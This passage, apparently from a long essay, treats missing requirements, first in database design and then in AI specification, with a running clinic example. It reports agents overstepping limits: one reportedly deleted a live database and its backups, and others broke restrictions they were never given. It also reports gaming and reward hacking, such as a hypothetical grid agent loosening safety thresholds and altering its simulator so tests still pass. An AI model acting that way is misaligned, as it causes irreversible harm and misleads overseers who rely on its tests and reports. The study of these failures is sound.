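The log also has no two letters with the same patient, sender and date. The analyst makes up a letter 105, identical to letter 101 except for its number, and asks whether it could arrive. The nurse says, "All the time. That's the paper copy. I bin it before I do the log."

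The check uncovered duplicates even though neither her description of the job nor the log contained one, because a duplicate is a new combination of values in columns that the log already has. For the ranking system, the analyst can likewise ask what should happen to letter 105 and make the reply a criterion. A language model could help by inventing further cases.

### Whether experts judge examples well

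The method depends on the expert giving the right answer about the invented row. Halpin writes that some experts are happy with diagrams and some understand rules in ordinary language, but that "all domain experts are good at working with concrete examples". A few months earlier, he had claimed only that examples help many experts decide whether something is a rule. He cites no study for either claim, and the earlier, weaker one is easier to believe.

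The experiments that favoured task questions offer some indirect support, but they tested recall, whereas a counterexample check relies on judgement.

Lukyanenko, Parsons and colleagues provide closer evidence in *Expecting the Unexpected*. They showed 108 business students photographs of local plants and animals, and let some of the students describe what they saw in their own words. Between 95% and 98% of the features this group listed were correct, even for species they did not know. People without technical vocabulary can evidently describe a concrete case accurately.

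Describing a photograph is still easier than deciding whether something could ever happen. To decide that, the expert has to search her memory or use her imagination, and she may say "no" when she means "not so far". If she accepts an impossible row, the database will fail to catch some typing errors, but if she rules out a possible one, the analyst will build in a false rule and the database will one day reject a genuine letter. It helps if the analyst follows every "no" by asking what prevents it, because "The hospital sets the targets" is a much better reason for a rule than "I've never seen one".

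### Forms that users draw themselves

An expert whose workplace has no suitable records can draw the forms she would like to have. Ramdoyal (2010), in *Reverse Engineering User-Drawn Form-Based Interfaces for Interactive Database Conceptual Analysis*, developed this idea at the University of Namur under the name RAINBOW. The user draws forms on a screen from a small set of parts, such as text fields, tables and lists of options. A program turns the forms into a draft schema and picks out labels with similar spellings or meanings, and the user decides whether they refer to the same thing. She then fills in the forms with sample data. The program finds rules that hold in the samples, including functional dependencies, and she confirms or rejects them. The full method ends with a prototype for her to try.

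Ramdoyal tested the approach with two secretaries at the university, each working with the same database analyst. One had handled student applications for 16 years. She drew an application form in 90 minutes, then took about 75 minutes to enter three examples from real paper applications. The session added only one interesting rule to the schema. She had also marked fields as mandatory while admitting that leaving them empty would not matter much, so an expert's first statement of a rule can be stricter than her practice.

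While working through the examples, the secretary and the analyst also found that every application needed at least one means of contact, and that only candidates with secondary education from outside Europe had to show that their certificate was equivalent. The program could not express either rule, so the analyst had to note them separately.

The analyst also drew his own schema before he saw the program's, and the two had essentially the same content. Because both came from the same sessions, their agreement is evidence that the program recorded what the secretary had said, but not that she had mentioned everything.

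An expert who draws a form isn't limited to the columns of old records. The clinic's nurse could include a box for withdrawn referrals even though no existing form has one. But she would have to think of withdrawals first, so the analyst would again be relying on free recall. The Namur secretary had an existing paper form in front of her and had sketched her own version before the session began.

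### Elements that no sample contains

An invented row puts new values in the columns that a sample already has, so the analyst can use it to test any combination of patient, sender, date and urgency, but not a column that is missing. For example, the nurse deals with withdrawn referrals by telephone and never logs them, so no row invented from the log's columns will show one.

Halpin's film example has the same gap. After working through the report, he adds a rule that nobody reviews a film the studio has cancelled. The report has no column for cancellations, and he introduces them with the word "suppose". The procedure gives an analyst a way to test whether a cancelled film can have reviewers, but she has to think of cancelled films herself.

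Montali tells analysts to collect material that covers all possible cases, and warns that most material is incomplete. One of his examples is an airline's map with arrows between the cities it connects. Reading the map aloud yields a single fact type, "City has a flight to City". A new system might also have to store details of each flight and the airports that serve each city, which the map doesn't show. Montali advises repeating the procedure for the new requirements, but this assumes that somebody has already stated them.

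An analyst sometimes learns of a missing element by luck. If she asks whether a doctor could write twice about the same patient in one month, the nurse might reply, "Yes, if he withdrew the first letter." The analyst should follow up on such a remark, but she can't count on hearing one. Someone who derives a rubric from past outputs has the same problem and needs another way to check for completeness.

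### What people do when the form has no place for their answer

A missing element can become harder to notice once a database is in use. Lukyanenko, Parsons, Wiersma and Maddah studied how this happens on NL Nature, a website where the public reports plants and animals. They randomly assigned new members to one of two entry forms and followed them for six months.

One form used classes fixed in advance, a list of 343 species that an ecology professor had drawn up and that members and biologists had updated over four years. Anyone who saw something not on the list could tick a box for an unknown species and explain in the comments. The other form accepted any name or description.

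| | Fixed list of species | Free description |
|---|---|---|
| People who opened the form | 42 | 39 |
| Sightings counted | 87 | 390 |
| Reports of species not on the list | 7 | 119 |

One person using the fixed list typed "otter". The form rejected the word because it isn't the name of a species, and the entry ended up as a little brown bat. Someone else tried "black bear scat" and, after two rejections, settled for "Black Bear". Neither record looks wrong, so an analyst who later sampled this database would find a bat and a bear and no sign of the otter or the droppings. On the free form, by contrast, one report led entomologists to a mosquito never before recorded in the region.

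The totals exaggerate the difference between the forms for a typical person. Four enthusiasts supplied 81% of the sightings on the free form. Without the four most active people in each group, the averages are 2.1 sightings per person on the free form and 1.4 on the fixed one. The spread that Lukyanenko and colleagues report for unlisted species also implies that one person contributed more than half of the 119. Still, a form that suits a few knowledgeable people is worth having if they are the ones who notice what the designer missed.

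Laboratory experiments give a better idea of how much a class leaves out. In *An Information Modeling Approach to Improve Quality of User-Generated Content* (Lukyanenko, 2014), 125 students listed the features of 18 plants and animals in photographs. Of the 7,330 features listed, 6,429 were more specific than the everyday class implied. For example, knowing that an animal is a bird tells you that it has feathers but not that it has a red breast. A database that stored only everyday classes such as "bird" would have lost 88% of the features the students reported.

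Lukyanenko also asked 66 students to identify 13 plants and animals. They were right 36% of the time when choosing from a list of species, 67% when the list included broader classes such as "bird", and 77% when they could write any name. He counted "bird" as correct for every bird, so part of the improvement came from the question being easier.

Answers to the easier question often leave out the species, which biologists usually need. In the experiment with 108 students, only a third of the free answers named a species when the plants and animals were familiar, and about one in twenty did when they were unfamiliar. Experts can recover some of the missing detail. Local experts who read only the listed features could name about 60% of the species they could recognise from a photograph. They can still work from a vague record, but not from an otter sighting that was never recorded because the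 form rejected it.

Lukyanenko and colleagues acknowledge that fixed classes work well when staff are trained, the subject is narrow and the designers know in advance how the data will be used. The clinic fits this description better than a public nature website, so it should lose less information. But a clerk who finds no option for a withdrawn referral may well choose "patient did not attend", and the record will look complete even though it is wrong.

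### Four conditions for the method

Halpin's procedure relies on four conditions that business databases usually meet. The easiest way to see them is to ask what would stop the analyst at each stage.

The method requires elements that somebody can name one by one, such as a sender or a date. The analyst could rewrite the nurse's sentences as elementary facts only if the clinic needed things of this kind. The method may not work for "looks odd", because an analyst would not know what to call the separate facts that make something odd.

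The procedure also requires existing records that contain those elements and that the expert knows well. Without them, the expert has nothing to read aloud and the analyst has no rows to alter. Suitable records may exist for most of a job but not for one part of it, as with withdrawals.

A counterexample check works only if the expert can recognize a wrong record on sight. She needs a few seconds to reject a row in which Ron Howard reviews his own film. If every invented case took her an hour, the analyst could test few rules, and if she changed her answers the following week, the analyst would have little reason to trust the results.

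These conditions never hold perfectly, so the finished schema will omit some things. The method is still tolerable because omissions are easy to repair. Halpin points out that if a film database later has to store each country's population, the analyst adds a new fact type and leaves the existing ones alone. In the same way, the clinic can add a place for withdrawals once somebody notices that it has none. It won't recover the withdrawals that staff failed to record in the meantime, but the analyst doesn't have to repeat the interviews or change the rest of the database.

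## What a missing requirement does in a database and in an AI system

If the clinic's database has no place for withdrawn referrals, a clerk will soon notice when a doctor rings to take a letter back, and will complain. The developers can then add a column. It stays empty for older letters, but an empty cell shows that nobody entered a value.

The repair takes little work because the clerk noticed the omission while doing her job. If she had picked a wrong option from a list, as the person who saw the otter did, the omission could have stayed hidden for much longer. In an AI system, omissions are usually hidden. A ranking system has to put the withdrawn letter somewhere, so it produces an answer even if its specification doesn't cover the case. Sometimes that answer is a default left over from the model's training. When developers train a system to maximise a proxy objective, the system may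 sacrifice things the objective omits to increase those it includes.

### Defaults that fill the gap

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often a language model's defaults match what people want. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks (travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of computer code). Some requirements came from developers' published prompts, and a language model proposed the others by brainstorming or looking for faults in sample outputs. People then picked out the ones they considered important. Each test prompt stated ten requirements, and the researchers checked the outputs against all 20, using short programs and a second language model whose judgments matched a person's 95.6% of the time.

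An unstated requirement counted as guessed if the model met it in more than 98% of outputs. Across Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and o3-mini, this happened in 41.1% of cases, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Guessed when unstated |
|---|---|
| Concerns format | 70.7% |
| Comes from developers' own prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every output | 53.2% |
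| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Emerged from faults in sample outputs | 21.5% |

The clinic's rule about withdrawn letters is a conditional requirement, like "warn about the weather if it could affect the planned activities". The pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes a model will make up for what the expert forgets, because only 14.3% of the requirements in the developers' prompts were conditional. Developers mostly wrote down things the model would often have done anyway and left out the ones it was likely to miss. The nurse did much the same when she described an ordinary morning.

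These models are old, and o3-mini, the strongest of them, guessed the most (44.7%), so current models probably do better. The task also matters, as the models guessed only 25.1% when Yang and colleagues added health advice and lesson planning. So the figures are a better guide to which requirements go missing than to how many.

A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop meeting it after an update. Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable text, although the prompt had not changed. In a database, by contrast, a column that worked before a vendor's software update still works after it.

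Noticing the omission takes longer too. If a requirement applies to a share *r* of inputs, the model breaks it in a share *v* of those, and a reader notices the fault with probability *n*, then the number of outputs someone must read to find it with probability *P* is:

N = log(1 − P) / log(1 − r·v·n)

If a requirement applies to a fifth of inputs, the model breaks it half the time, and the reader always notices, the reader must see 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of catching a violation. Withdrawn letters are rarer. If they make up 2% of the post, the system misplaces half of them, and the nurse notices half of those errors, she must read 598 rankings of single letters to have the same chance, and start again after every update. An analyst who had thought of withdrawals could have established the requirement with one question.

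Putting every known requirement in the prompt can make a model less likely to meet them, whereas a database stores 19 columns as reliably as one. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one stated. With 19 stated together, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements interfered with each other, such as explaining code to a beginner and describing how it handles errors. Compliance with others fell for no obvious reason.

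Yang and colleagues got better results from a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. It raised average compliance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But the program scored each candidate prompt against the full list, including the requirements the prompt left out, so somebody still had to elicit them all.

### Agents that act on incomplete instructions

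An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when part of the task is missing. It used five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-v4 and GLM-5.3 families, each in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Every agent attempted each of 48 tasks three times with full instructions and three times with each of six kinds of gap, for a total of 20,160 runs.

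The researchers scored completion and compliance separately. A run counted as compliant if it followed every restriction in the full instructions, including any the agent had not received.

| Missing from the instructions | Completed the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
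| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal is a bit like a missing column, because the work doesn't get done and somebody will probably ask why. When the restrictions were missing, agents finished as often as before, but every finished run broke at least one of the missing restrictions. A user who checked only whether the job was done would have seen no difference.

The 4.7% partly reflects the test design. The test environments contained tools that gave access to protected information, and the researchers had removed the rule against using them, so an agent had to infer the prohibition from little evidence. A new employee might fail some of these tests too. When the instructions mentioned the restrictions but left their extent unclear, compliance was 46.6%. The agents seldom asked about restrictions, and Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the requests they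 made would have raised the bottom-right figure only to 3.2%.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release, each worded in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked without asking permission for each step. Depending on the agent, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted changed the wrong object or went further than the job required. As a share of all runs, including those in which the agent did not act, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

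How precisely the instruction named the target made the most difference. Of the runs where the agent acted, 67.9% were correct and stayed within bounds when the instruction named the target exactly, compared with 8.6% when it used the vaguest wording, such as "the old one". The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the consequences were contained and 64.0% when they could spread. Two of the three models in the study were small, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, so the best current models may be more careful.

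Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent meant to be working on a test system reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups. Adding the missing instruction afterwards would protect the next database but would not restore the deleted one. The clinic would face a smaller version of this risk if it let its system cancel duplicate referrals. An instruction to cancel "the old one" could apply to several referral letters, and a patient whose only referral was cancelled might wait months before asking about it.

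### How optimisation uses up what the objective leaves out

A default can be right or wrong more or less by chance. When developers train a system to maximise a proxy objective, the harm to whatever they left out is more systematic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe it with a model that has four parts:

- **The world.** A state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
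- **The person.** Her utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- **The limit on resources.** A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Once the resources are used up, more of one thing means less of another.
- **The system.** It receives a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*, and keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches the highest value that feasible states allow.

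Their first theorem applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. If the state of the world settles while a system optimizes such a proxy, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an included one, so the state would not have settled.

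This need not be a disaster, since the outcome at the floor may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose that for every level of utility *u*, the set of states within the resource limit that are at least that good, ignoring the floors, is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that pushing any attribute far enough in any direction is either impossible or gives a result worse than *u*. Then for every incomplete proxy and every *u*, optimisation eventually takes utility down to *u* or below, provided that the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *u*, a system can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit without this guaranteed loss.

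Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

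Suppose the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole 100. The system raises the first two values to *x*, and the last two fall to *y*. Then 2x² + 2y² = 100, so x² + y² = 50, and utility is 2x + 2y.

| First two (*x*) | Last two (*y*) | Proxy (2*x*) | Utility (2*x* + 2*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises with each row of the table. Utility also rises at first, from 16 to 20, because the site started with too little revenue and engagement. Anyone who evaluated the system during this stage would have correctly concluded that it was working. Utility then falls back to 16 and ends at 14.1. The last step has the worst tradeoff, because the proxy gains about 0.14 while the last two attributes lose 1 each.

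The loss is bounded here because cutting an attribute below zero would not free any resources. The square of −3 uses as much of the 100 as the square of 3, so the system gains nothing by going below zero, and utility never falls below 14.1. The loss can be unlimited only if further cuts keep freeing resources. Suppose that each unit below zero freed one more unit of the 100. With a floor of −50 for the last two attributes, the system would reach *x* = 10 and utility would be −80. With a floor of −350, it would reach *x* = 20 and utility would be −660. The proxy only doubles between these two cases, but lowering the floor further would reduce utility without limit.

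The clinic has a limited number of appointments. If the reward counts only urgent patients seen within two weeks, the first improvements may be exactly what everybody wanted. After that, the system can increase its reward only by holding appointments back from routine patients. The objective doesn't include their waiting time, so the reward doesn't fall when they wait longer.

### Changing the objective at intervals

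Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to let a person replace the proxy from time to time. To choose the new proxy, she needs to know which attributes currently give the most utility for the resources they use. An attribute's sensitivity, the ratio of ∂U/∂sᵢ to ∂C/∂sᵢ, measures this. In the website example, it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers picked the right pair. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1. Beyond that point, the neglected pair would give more utility for the same resources, so somebody who reviewed the proxy in time would stop the system there, with utility at 20, the most the resources allow.

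The general result needs more assumptions. Utility must be concave and the resource function convex, which loosely means that gains shrink and costs grow as an attribute rises, and both must be smooth. The system must be efficient, lowering an unmentioned attribute only to gain something it is rewarded for. If the proxy then contains the *J* most sensitive attributes, any gain in the proxy close to the current state is also a real gain. By repeating this, the person can keep making real gains until the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and it must not interfere with her ability to replace its objective.

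This is closer to how a database gets repaired, but a database's designers can wait for the clerk to complain. The website's designers have to act while the proxy is still rising and all their charts show improvement. The proof also assumes that the person knows how sensitive every attribute is, including those outside the proxy. She knows what she wants but can't fit all of it into the objective. The remedy therefore does little for a requirement that nobody has thought of, at least until the damage is large enough to notice, and the clinic would still have to elicit such requirements.

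Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a system that keeps every unmentioned attribute unchanged. This prevents the loss but can also prevent the gain. In the website example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100, which leaves revenue and engagement stuck at 1 each and utility at 16. Such a system is also hard to build when nobody can list what it should leave unchanged.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a more pessimistic result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give a lower bound on how much information about a designer's wishes a fixed objective that scores only outcomes must contain to be safe when a highly capable system pursues it. The bound is the product of two quantities. The first grows as a safe outcome becomes harder to single out. The second grows as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be attainable, because the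 objective then has to cover many alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that the bound could reach millions or billions of terabytes.

They accept that a designer can usually patch any single failure once somebody has identified it, but object that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In their example, an agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid both changes, but would have to think of them first.

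The size of the bound depends on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the bound stays very large. Still, the models in Yang and colleagues' experiment met many unstated requirements, which suggests that a fairly short instruction can convey a lot to a system that has learned from human writing. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a system under weak enough optimisation pressure can be useful even when its objective contains little information. If a clinic uses its ranking system for suggestions and trains it no harder than necessary, the system is further from the danger than the theorem's ideal maximiser.

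### Experiments with reward functions

Earlier experiments had shown the same effect in simulations. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish three ways a proxy can go wrong, using road traffic as an example. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions, for instance by giving too little weight to the carbon emissions from hard acceleration. An ontological misspecification uses a different measure of the same concept, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. A misspecification of scope measures the right thing over too small an area, so a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion into side streets.

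Researchers built nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings. Five led to worse results on the true objective, and in four of those, results worsened suddenly as the researchers made the model larger. In one traffic simulation, the system controlled cars joining a highway. Small models merged the cars into traffic, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway could go faster, but the people in the stopped cars never got to work. Tests on the smaller models would not have revealed this problem.

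By Pan and colleagues' tally, only one of the four misweighted proxies did harm, compared with four of the five that used a different measure or a narrower scope. Nine cases are too few for a general rule. But at least two of the harmful proxies left something out entirely, the political cost of pandemic restrictions in one and the expense of a diabetes treatment in the other, and a missing term would plausibly do more damage than an underweighted one.

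Professional designers make such mistakes even in very small problems. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to train an agent in a grid of 16 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. To write the reward function, each expert chose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

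Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward function under which the behaviour earning the most reward was clearly different from what they intended, and 68% wrote one that worked less well with learning algorithms or settings other than those they had chosen. The list of elements in this experiment was complete, so a complete list is evidently not enough. Booth and colleagues found that the experts tended to treat reward as a mark for how good each step was, whereas the algorithm adds the rewards up over time. For example, it seems reasonable to reward drinking because it is a good step, but if the reward is high enough, the agent does best by standing at the water and never going to eat.

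In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Language models now do much of this work, writing a reward function and revising it based on the behaviour it produces. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods and reports that they can still produce high scores through harmful behaviour. A simulated robot that was meant to scratch a patient's itch did well on the benchmark's main score, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The robot lost points on a second score based on what patients prefer, but a developer who looked only at the main score would have had no reason to revise the reward function.

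### Why some omissions are unavoidable

Economists and lawyers have long dealt with the same difficulty in contracts. A complete contract would state what each side owes the other in all circumstances, and almost nobody writes one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. Neither side intends the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas, but the order covers neither case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for such gaps with reasons why reward functions are incomplete, and most of these reasons have an equivalent at the clinic.

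| Why a contract is incomplete | The equivalent in a reward function | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | The designers do not foresee a side effect | Withdrawn letters |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | More design work costs too much | A rule for a letter that comes once in five years |
| A court could not observe or verify the fact | No known method can train a system on it | What makes a letter look odd |
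| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The developers plan to revise the reward | Whether a ten-week wait outranks a slightly worse complaint |

Better questions help mainly with the first row. A clinic with an excellent analyst would still leave out a rule for the very rare letter, because preventing the occasional mistake would not justify the work of writing it. The clinic might also sensibly put off the question about waiting times until it had seen some rankings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

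Incomplete contracts mostly work anyway, because law and custom supply terms that the parties never wrote down. If the pea harvest fails, a court can decide what the two sides would have agreed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. A language model's defaults already fill some gaps, because the model learned from text by people who know the customs. But the clinic can discover those defaults only by testing them, and the next update may change them, whereas a seller can look up contract law before signing and the law rarely changes suddenly. The clinic should therefore list every known requirement, including those it leaves out of the prompt, and test each new version against the whole list before the nurse relies on it.

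## Language models as interviewers

For a new AI system, the clinic may lack the records that a database analyst would start from. The referral log gave the analyst rows to read aloud and alter. But the clinic may also want its ranking system to give a one-line reason for each letter's place. The nurse has never written such reasons down, so this part of the job does not meet the condition that records already exist.

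A language model might make up for this by inventing records. It could write a referral letter that asks for a routine appointment but mentions that the patient has coughed up blood, then ask the nurse where the letter belongs and why. The analyst's invented rows could only recombine the columns of the log, whereas a model trained on text about hospitals might also produce a letter that withdraws an earlier one. The same model could also conduct the rest of the interview.

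### Generative active task elicitation

Much of the current research on this idea starts from Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In their method, generative active task elicitation, a language model questions a person, and the transcript becomes the specification. The model then uses the transcript to predict how that person would judge new cases. The method aims to make this sum as small as possible, averaged over people:

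α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here *s* is the specification and C(s) is the time and effort the person spent on it. The person's judgements are *f*, the predictions from the specification are f̂(s), and A measures how far the two disagree. The weights α and β set the relative importance of effort and disagreement. A clinic where a wrong ranking could harm a patient would make β large and accept a longer interview.

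The model can ask three types of question:

- It can invent a case for the person to judge, such as whether a website should accept the address "user.name+alias@example.co.uk".
- It can ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health.
- It can ask an open-ended question, such as which hobbies the person has and why.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 388 people, most of them recruited online. Each person dealt with one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. They had five minutes to answer questions from GPT-4, write a short description of their preferences, or label existing articles, depending on their group. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and the researchers recorded how much probability GPT-4 had given to each person's actual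 answer. Because the time was the same for everyone, the experiment could compare agreement without assigning values to α and β.

The interviews beat the written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three subjects, though not always by a statistically significant margin. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less.

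Only articles had a large stock of real examples, so the results for this subject are directly relevant to the condition of existing records. Interviews, especially with open-ended questions, predicted people's choices significantly better than labelling real articles did. Existing records may therefore matter less than the database method suggests, at least when the person has time to look at only a few.

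The email task is the closest to writing rules for a database column. Invented cases were the only type of question that significantly improved predictions on this task over asking nothing. Written descriptions made predictions slightly worse than no information. This may be chance, but some participants had written rules they did not hold. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". That person recognised an acceptable address more reliably than they could state the rule, as the counterexample check assumes people do.

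However, the participants were describing their own tastes and opinions, which are much simpler than a nurse's job, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. Researchers have since built tests that count the requirements an interviewer misses, and have trained models to choose better questions.

### Requirements hidden in a simulated client

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test called ReqElicitGym from descriptions of 101 websites in an existing benchmark. Three doctoral students expanded each description into a full set of requirements, then wrote a vague opening request that left some of them out. For example, a request might mention a search function without saying what visitors can search by. The test has 632 of these hidden requirements, about six per website.

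A language model plays the client, with the hidden requirements in its instructions. It gives one away only when the interviewer asks about it, and never volunteers anything. A second model checks after each question whether the interviewer has hit a hidden requirement. The main score is recall:

recall = hidden requirements found ÷ all hidden requirements

The interviewer asks one question at a time and can stop at any point, up to a limit of 20 turns. Jin and colleagues tested seven models, first without reasoning and then with reasoning before each question.

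| Interviewer | Recall, direct | Recall, reasoning first | Average turns, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 19% | 11.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 20% | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 20% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 11% | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 14% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 10% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 7% | 6.4 |

Some models scored badly partly because they stopped too soon. An interviewer that asks four questions is unlikely to uncover six requirements, however good the questions are. Stopping early doesn't explain GPT-5.2's low score, since it used nearly all of its 20 turns and found only 13% of the requirements. Reasoning before asking helped every model reach relevant questions earlier, but did not reliably increase the number of requirements they found.

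The models almost never discovered requirements about style, meaning the site's layout and appearance. DeepSeek found 48% of the requirements about how visitors interact with the site and 46% of those about content, but only 1% of those about style. No other model found more than 1% of the style requirements. The simulated client would have answered a question about layout, so the models probably hardly ever asked one. The opening requests describe what the website should do, and following up on each function they mention would not lead a model to ask about appearance. Human analysts missed the recycling plant's paperwork in much the same way.

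To test whether the simulated client behaved like a person, Jin and colleagues replayed 555 turns from 33 interviews with people about software for a hair salon and a ski resort. The simulated client disclosed something in 8% of the cases where the person had not, and disclosed nothing in 13% of the cases where the person had. The match is reasonably close, but the researchers had told the simulated client whether each question was relevant, which made it easier to match the person.

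### Interviews guided by an outline

If the models miss style because nothing prompts them to ask about it, an outline of the subject should help. The same group went on to test this with a system called OntoAgent, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *From Chat to Interview*, based on an ontology, here a tree of the things that clients of earlier projects had cared about. The tree has three levels:

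1. The broad aspects, which experts supply, are interaction, content and style.
2. Under each aspect are features such as login or search.
3. Under each feature are details to settle, such as how to sort the search results, each with a question attached.

A language model builds the lower two levels from descriptions of other websites, using five for each type of site in the main experiment. During the interview, OntoAgent ranks the branches by relevance to the client's opening request, asks about the most promising detail, and reranks the remaining details after each answer. If the client doesn't want a login, OntoAgent drops every question about logins. After several fruitless questions on one aspect, it asks whether the client has any other requirements of that kind before abandoning that aspect.

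With GPT-5.1 as the underlying model, OntoAgent raised recall from 13% in free-form chat to 69%. The best competing method, which prompted the model with a list of common interviewing mistakes, reached 52%. Adding only the tree to free-form chat raised recall to 41%, and the ranking and pruning steps raised it to 69%. OntoAgent found 55% of the style requirements, compared with 17% for the best competitor. The choice of model mattered much less than the outline. Claude Opus 4.5, which had found 8% in the earlier test, found 63% with OntoAgent.

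The gain is probably larger than a clinic could expect, because the tree and the test websites came from separate parts of the same benchmark. If descriptions in that benchmark usually specify a site's appearance, a tree built from some of them will contain the right questions for the others. OntoAgent still needs existing records, though they can come from other people's projects. A clinic that is among the first to use AI to rank letters may find few such projects.

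Jin and colleagues also had six students play the salon owner or the ski resort's manager. The students rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.9 on a seven-point scale and the best competitor's at 5.1. A student playing a salon owner from a page of instructions doesn't have the long-standing habits that a real owner might forget to mention, so the ratings are better evidence that the interviews were pleasant and orderly than that they were complete.

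### Inferring requirements from a transcript

A model can also look for requirements in an interview that a person has already conducted. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called LENS on twelve interviews, each about an hour long, at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. Company staff had asked analysts, managers and directors about their work.

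The underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first listed the requirements that speakers had stated outright. It produced 22, of which 16 were correct, and missed none. Precision (the share of its items that were correct) was therefore 73%, and recall was 100%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 84.4%

This was the best result from four settings for the model's randomness, and the worst was 56.5% on the same interviews. Most mistakes occurred when a speaker mentioned doing something by hand and the model treated this as a request to automate it.

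LENS then received a description of the company's software and inferred requirements that nobody had stated. For example, team leaders wrote up their meetings with each analyst by hand, so LENS proposed generating the notes automatically. Two experts from the company who had not co-written the study rated 104 such proposals. On average, they thought 75% would save a moderate or large amount of time, although they agreed only moderately about which ones.

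The experts judged whether each proposal would save time, not whether a system without it would fail anyone, so a proposal they rated useful may not be needed. eSentire could turn down the automatic notes and carry on as before, but the clinic can't safely ignore withdrawals. The experts also saw only what LENS had proposed, so their ratings don't measure how many needed requirements it missed.

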